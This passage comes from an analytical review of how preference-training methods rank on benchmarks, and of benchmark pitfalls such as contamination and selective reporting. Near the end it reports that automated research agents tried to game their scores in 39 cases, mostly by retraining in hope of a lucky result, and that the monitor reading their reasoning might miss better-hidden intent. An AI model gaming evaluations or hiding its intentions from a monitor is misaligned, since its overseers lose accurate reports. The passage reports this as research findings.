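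The 7B models also differ in that Li trained them with LoRA instead of updating all the weights. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li trained 3B models both ways:

| Method at 3B | All weights, original run | All weights, result in the comparison | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.04 | 18.35 | 18.04 |
| DPO | 16.45 | 14.44 | 16.00 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 | 6.90 |

Li concludes that LoRA made no detectable difference and that model size causes the reversal. But the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO match the original full-training scores to the second decimal. LoRA and full training update different weights, so they should rarely produce exactly the same number of correct answers, and even more rarely for two of three methods. Someone may have copied the scores, or the LoRA setting may not have taken effect. Even if the scores are right, they come from models that mostly failed on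 format, so they are weak evidence of how LoRA affects a model that can format its answers. A full-training run at 7B would settle the question, but Li's hardware couldn't support one.

All of this comes from a single-author preprint on one model family. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on Llama models, KTO ranked below DPO and SimPO at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, so rankings don't always reverse with size. However, that study included no model as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

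### From school maths to other tests

Li also ran the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, and on three general tests of science questions and common sense. The gaps between methods almost disappeared:

| Method at 1.5B | GSM8K | MATH | Average of three general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.16 | – | 59.30 |
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
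| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 | 59.01 |

The spread from best to worst is 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the general tests. Without SimPO, the GSM8K spread would be 8.9 points.

The ranking from GSM8K is not visible in the MATH results, but they don't show that it reversed. Li describes them as another inversion because SimPO rises from last place to second. However, a difference of 0.54 points is 27 problems out of 5,000, and each MATH score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so five equally good models would produce an order like this by chance.

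The results also don't show that the choice of method is "entirely irrelevant" outside the training task, which is Li's claim about the general tests. No model's average on those tests differed from the starting model's by more than 0.3 points. About 150 small updates on school maths didn't change how the models answer questions about science or everyday situations, so there was nothing for the methods to differ on. The same explanation may apply to the MATH results, but there is no starting-model score to check it against. When the training data does affect scores on general tests, methods can differ, as ORPO and DPO did on world knowledge in SOS-Bench.

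This weakens the ranking of priorities Li draws from the study. Li estimates the effect of model size at about 50 points, the training paradigm at about 10, online versus offline training at about 9, and the loss function at about 1. The last figure conflicts with the GSM8K table, where the four preference losses differed by 13.6 points at 1.5B and by 5.6 at 7B. The estimates also apply only to one task, which the models were trained on. On MATH, every difference between the methods is below 1 point.

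Differences in familiarity, rather than ability, can make related tests rank models differently. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of maths questions. The rankings differed when the models took the tests directly but agreed much better after every model had first practised on each task, so some models had evidently been more familiar with one kind of question. The experiment compared models rather than training methods, but OXRL could use a similar check. If SimPO's 1.5B model caught up after brief practice on GSM8K-style prompts, its low GSM8K score would reflect how it answers such prompts more than how well it can calculate, as its ordinary MATH score already suggests.

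### Simulated robots as a cheap test

If the ranking of methods depends on model size and task, a small experiment may be a poor guide to a large one. Relying on small experiments is very tempting because they are much faster. In OXRL, a 1.5B run took about 20 minutes and a 7B run about 6 GPU-hours. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) moved much further from large-scale experiments by testing the methods on a simulated robot.

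The robot has four legs and already knows how to walk. It has to learn to walk without using one of them, much as an assistant that can already write has to learn a new style. Each preference pair contains two recordings of the robot moving from the same starting position, instead of two answers, and the simulator's reward determines which is better. The original robot scores 1,700 on the new task, and one trained directly on that task scores 3,900. Because each run takes little compute, every result is an average over 25 trained robots, far more than in any language-model study in this field.

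The team also used the simulator to damage the data on purpose. With clean labels, SimPO scored 3,683, the highest of the eight published preference methods. With 30% of the labels flipped, its score fell to −3,828, the lowest of all, while plain SFT still scored 2,049. Methods with an SFT term in the loss, such as ORPO, handled wrong labels better but learned less from clean ones.

Alfano and colleagues then trained language models and compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval. They also tested a method of their own, TA-MPO, which starts with mostly SFT and gradually shifts weight to a SimPO-style loss. It comes in three schedules. If $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training, the weight on the preference part is $t$, $t^2$, or a curve that stays near zero and rises steeply around $t = 0.75$. The last three columns give length-controlled win rates:

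| Method | Robot, clean labels | Robot, 10% flipped | Gemma-7B, DPO-Mix data | Gemma-7B, Capybara data | Mistral-7B, DPO-Mix data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 3,683 | 2,314 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,967 | 21.9 | 25.3 | 21.7 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,841 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| TA-MPO, $t$ | 3,577 | 3,106 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| TA-MPO, $t^2$ | 3,625 | 3,443 | 23.2 | 29.6 | 27.7 |
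| TA-MPO, late switch | 3,352 | 2,725 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 30.6 |

For the four published methods, the robot rankings predict the language-model rankings roughly, but not reliably. SimPO led on the robot with clean labels, but DPO led in all three language-model tests. The robot ranking with 10% of labels flipped matches the Capybara ranking exactly, and the clean-label ranking is close to the other two. A developer who knew how noisy the data was might have chosen the right robot ranking, but with only four methods, a match could easily be luck. SimPO's language-model scores may also be too low because the team trained it with a β of 0.05.

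The robot results failed to predict how the three schedules would rank on language models. On the robot, $t^2$ came first and the late switch last, with both clean and noisy labels. On language models, the late switch came first and $t^2$ last every time, so anyone who had used the robot to choose a schedule would have picked the worst one. Two of the gaps on language models were under half a point, however.

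The team also used the robot to search for new loss functions, training 256 robots at a time with slightly different losses and moving towards the ones that worked. Some of the resulting losses beat every published method on the robot, but the more flexible ones performed poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect that these losses fitted the robot task too closely. The robot's data covers most situations it can get into, which no text dataset does, and the search shaped each loss only over the narrow range of probabilities that occur on the robot.

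One general lesson did carry over. The successful losses kept widening the gap in probability between the two recordings after the better one had become the more probable. Alfano and colleagues built TA-MPO on that observation, and it had the best raw win rate in all three language-model tests. With length control, it led DPO in two of the three, by about 1 point. A test that takes little compute may therefore be more useful for finding ideas than for choosing between them.

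### Predicting a long run from a short one

A less drastic saving is to keep the model and the task and shorten the training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how far this works for online training on maths problems. They describe a run with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of problems solved after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the share solved at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that $R(C)$ approaches as computing time grows without limit, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ determines how steeply $R(C)$ rises.

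Two such curves can cross. Suppose both methods start at 20% and have $B = 1$. The quick method has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from its start to its ceiling in 1,000 hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 61% and takes 3,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the quick method leads by 35% to 30%. The curves cross at about 4,500 hours, and after 100,000 hours the slow method leads by 60% to 50%. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which a method that looked better on a small budget did worse when they extended the curve. The type of loss and the number format in the model's last layer changed the ceiling, while most other choices changed only the speed.

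The remedy is to compare fitted ceilings instead of scores at a single point in training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted the curve on the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000. But this only doubles the compute, on the same model and with test problems from the same source as the training data. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because early results are too erratic, and this excluded portion is six times the budget of Li's whole study. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds that nobody can reliably determine the ceiling from a run that stops before the curve flattens.

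Researchers have had some success predicting trends across model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the same formula for how reward grows with the amount of preference data fitted models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. That helps someone decide how much data to collect, but two methods could both follow the formula and still rank differently at different model sizes.

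Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO as the best loss for their 8-billion-parameter model, but in OXRL it scored 5%, far worse than no training. Model size could be part of the reason. The two papers may also be using the same name for different losses, since Li describes CISPO as working on whole answers, whereas Khatri and colleagues' formula works token by token.

### What happens when people aim for the score

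A ranking can also lose its meaning even when the models and tasks stay the same, because people start optimizing for it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This happens to benchmarks in several ways, not all of which involve cheating.

Contamination means that test questions end up in the training data. A developer may collect a large set of maths problems from the web without noticing that some come from GSM8K's test set. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that nothing in the training run then looks wrong. The loss falls and the test score rises, as they would if the model had improved. Finding the problem requires a check outside the run, such as testing the model on questions written after the training data is complete.

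Contamination means training on actual test items, not practicing on similar tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) makes this distinction and searches about 6 million training examples for test items. By its standard, OXRL's own training is uncontaminated, since it uses GSM8K's training problems and tests on others. Developers also have to decide how much overlap to tolerate. The makers of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, drop any dataset that overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in one of their tests. On GSM8K, 2% would be 26 questions, the same as SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B.

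The starting model may be contaminated, meaning that it saw the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of the models in OXRL, the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem version of MATH. The model completed more than half of the problems word for word. Even if every method starts from the same contaminated model, one may score well because it draws out remembered answers, and its lead might then vanish on a model that has never seen the test.

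Selective reporting can raise a published score without any change to the model. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and publishes only the best score, luck raises that score by about two standard errors on average. On a judged test with a standard error of 2 points, that is a gain of about 4 points. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. In their simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the expected Arena score by about 100 points. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Their main recommendation is that the Arena publish every score, including those of versions a company would rather withdraw.

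Developers can also train on the kind of question a benchmark uses. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They attribute most of this gain to fitting to the Arena rather than to general improvement. The companies with the most popular models receive far more Arena data than anyone else.

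SOS-Bench is exposed to these problems because its component tests are public, so a developer who wants a high safety score knows which twelve datasets to study. Fixing the list of tests prevents people from choosing tests after seeing the results, but it also lets them aim for those tests in advance.

### Tuning on some tests and confirming on others

The standard defence is to keep some tests out of reach during development. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), where AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods against ten faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents trained small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

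Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tuning tests. The agents knew the names of these tests but never saw the questions. For each test $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

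$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^{0}}{1 - s_b^{0}}$$

Here $s_b$ is the trained model's score and $s_b^{0}$ is the untrained model's. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 60%, 60% and 1% on three tests, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is 15%, so an agent that neglects one test scores poorly overall.

Three more checks followed. A method failed the first if the model clearly lost ability in general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) or following instructions (IFEval). The second was a held-out test whose name and questions the agents never saw. The third was a set of audits with Petri, in which another model invents conversations designed to bring out the fault.

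The agents tried 1,601 methods. For each of the ten faults, the method with the best tuning score also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the fault in nearly all the Petri audits. These results are better evidence than a high tuning score, because the best score among about 150 methods will be partly due to luck that doesn't carry over to new questions.

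In an extra experiment, gains from tuning on a single test largely failed to carry over to related tests. When the agents had only one test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads), their best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but −12% and 2% on two related tests. For jailbreaks, three teams of agents each tuned on one refusal test, and each winner's average change on the tests it hadn't tuned on was close to zero. On StrongREJECT, which is also part of SOS-Bench, the easiest way to raise the score was to refuse more. Methods that failed a check for excessive refusal achieved 95% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for those that passed.

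Another experiment conflicts with Li's view that the loss function matters least. When the agents could use only SFT against flattery, their best method achieved 4.5% of the possible improvement, even with complete freedom over the data. Allowing them to add a loss that keeps the model close to its own unpressured answers raised this to 18.7%. Chen and colleagues did only one run of each kind and did not repeat the held-out test for these methods.

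### Where the checks were weak

The check for lost ability could reliably detect only large drops because it used 200 or 300 questions per test. A method usually failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet all ten passed. The check would have missed the knowledge losses of 1 to 2 points that DPO caused in SOS-Bench. Each test would need about 8,000 questions to catch a 2-point drop under the same rule.

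The audits supported the ranking only in part. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places on the tuning leaderboard. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Approximate place on the tuning leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
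| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The tuning score separated poor methods from decent ones, but the top-ranked method was hardly safer than one from the middle of the ranking. With four methods per fault and 100 audits each, small gains near the top could have gone undetected. Still, a developer who cares about the audit results has little reason to choose the method ranked first over the one ranked tenth.

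The agents also tried to cheat in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, they retrained the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, which is a form of selective reporting. One such rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported result. A monitor found these cases by reading the agents' reasoning, so it might miss an agent that hid its intentions more carefully.

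For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

The last experiment did not separate tuning from confirmation. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%, using only about 2,400 training examples. Petri, which had served as an independent check on the small models, now produced the score being optimised. The team did reject versions that refused too much or seemed to recognise the test. To find out whether the 65% is as good evidence of alignment as the earlier Petri scores, someone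 would have to audit the model with scenarios and a judge that were not used to select it.
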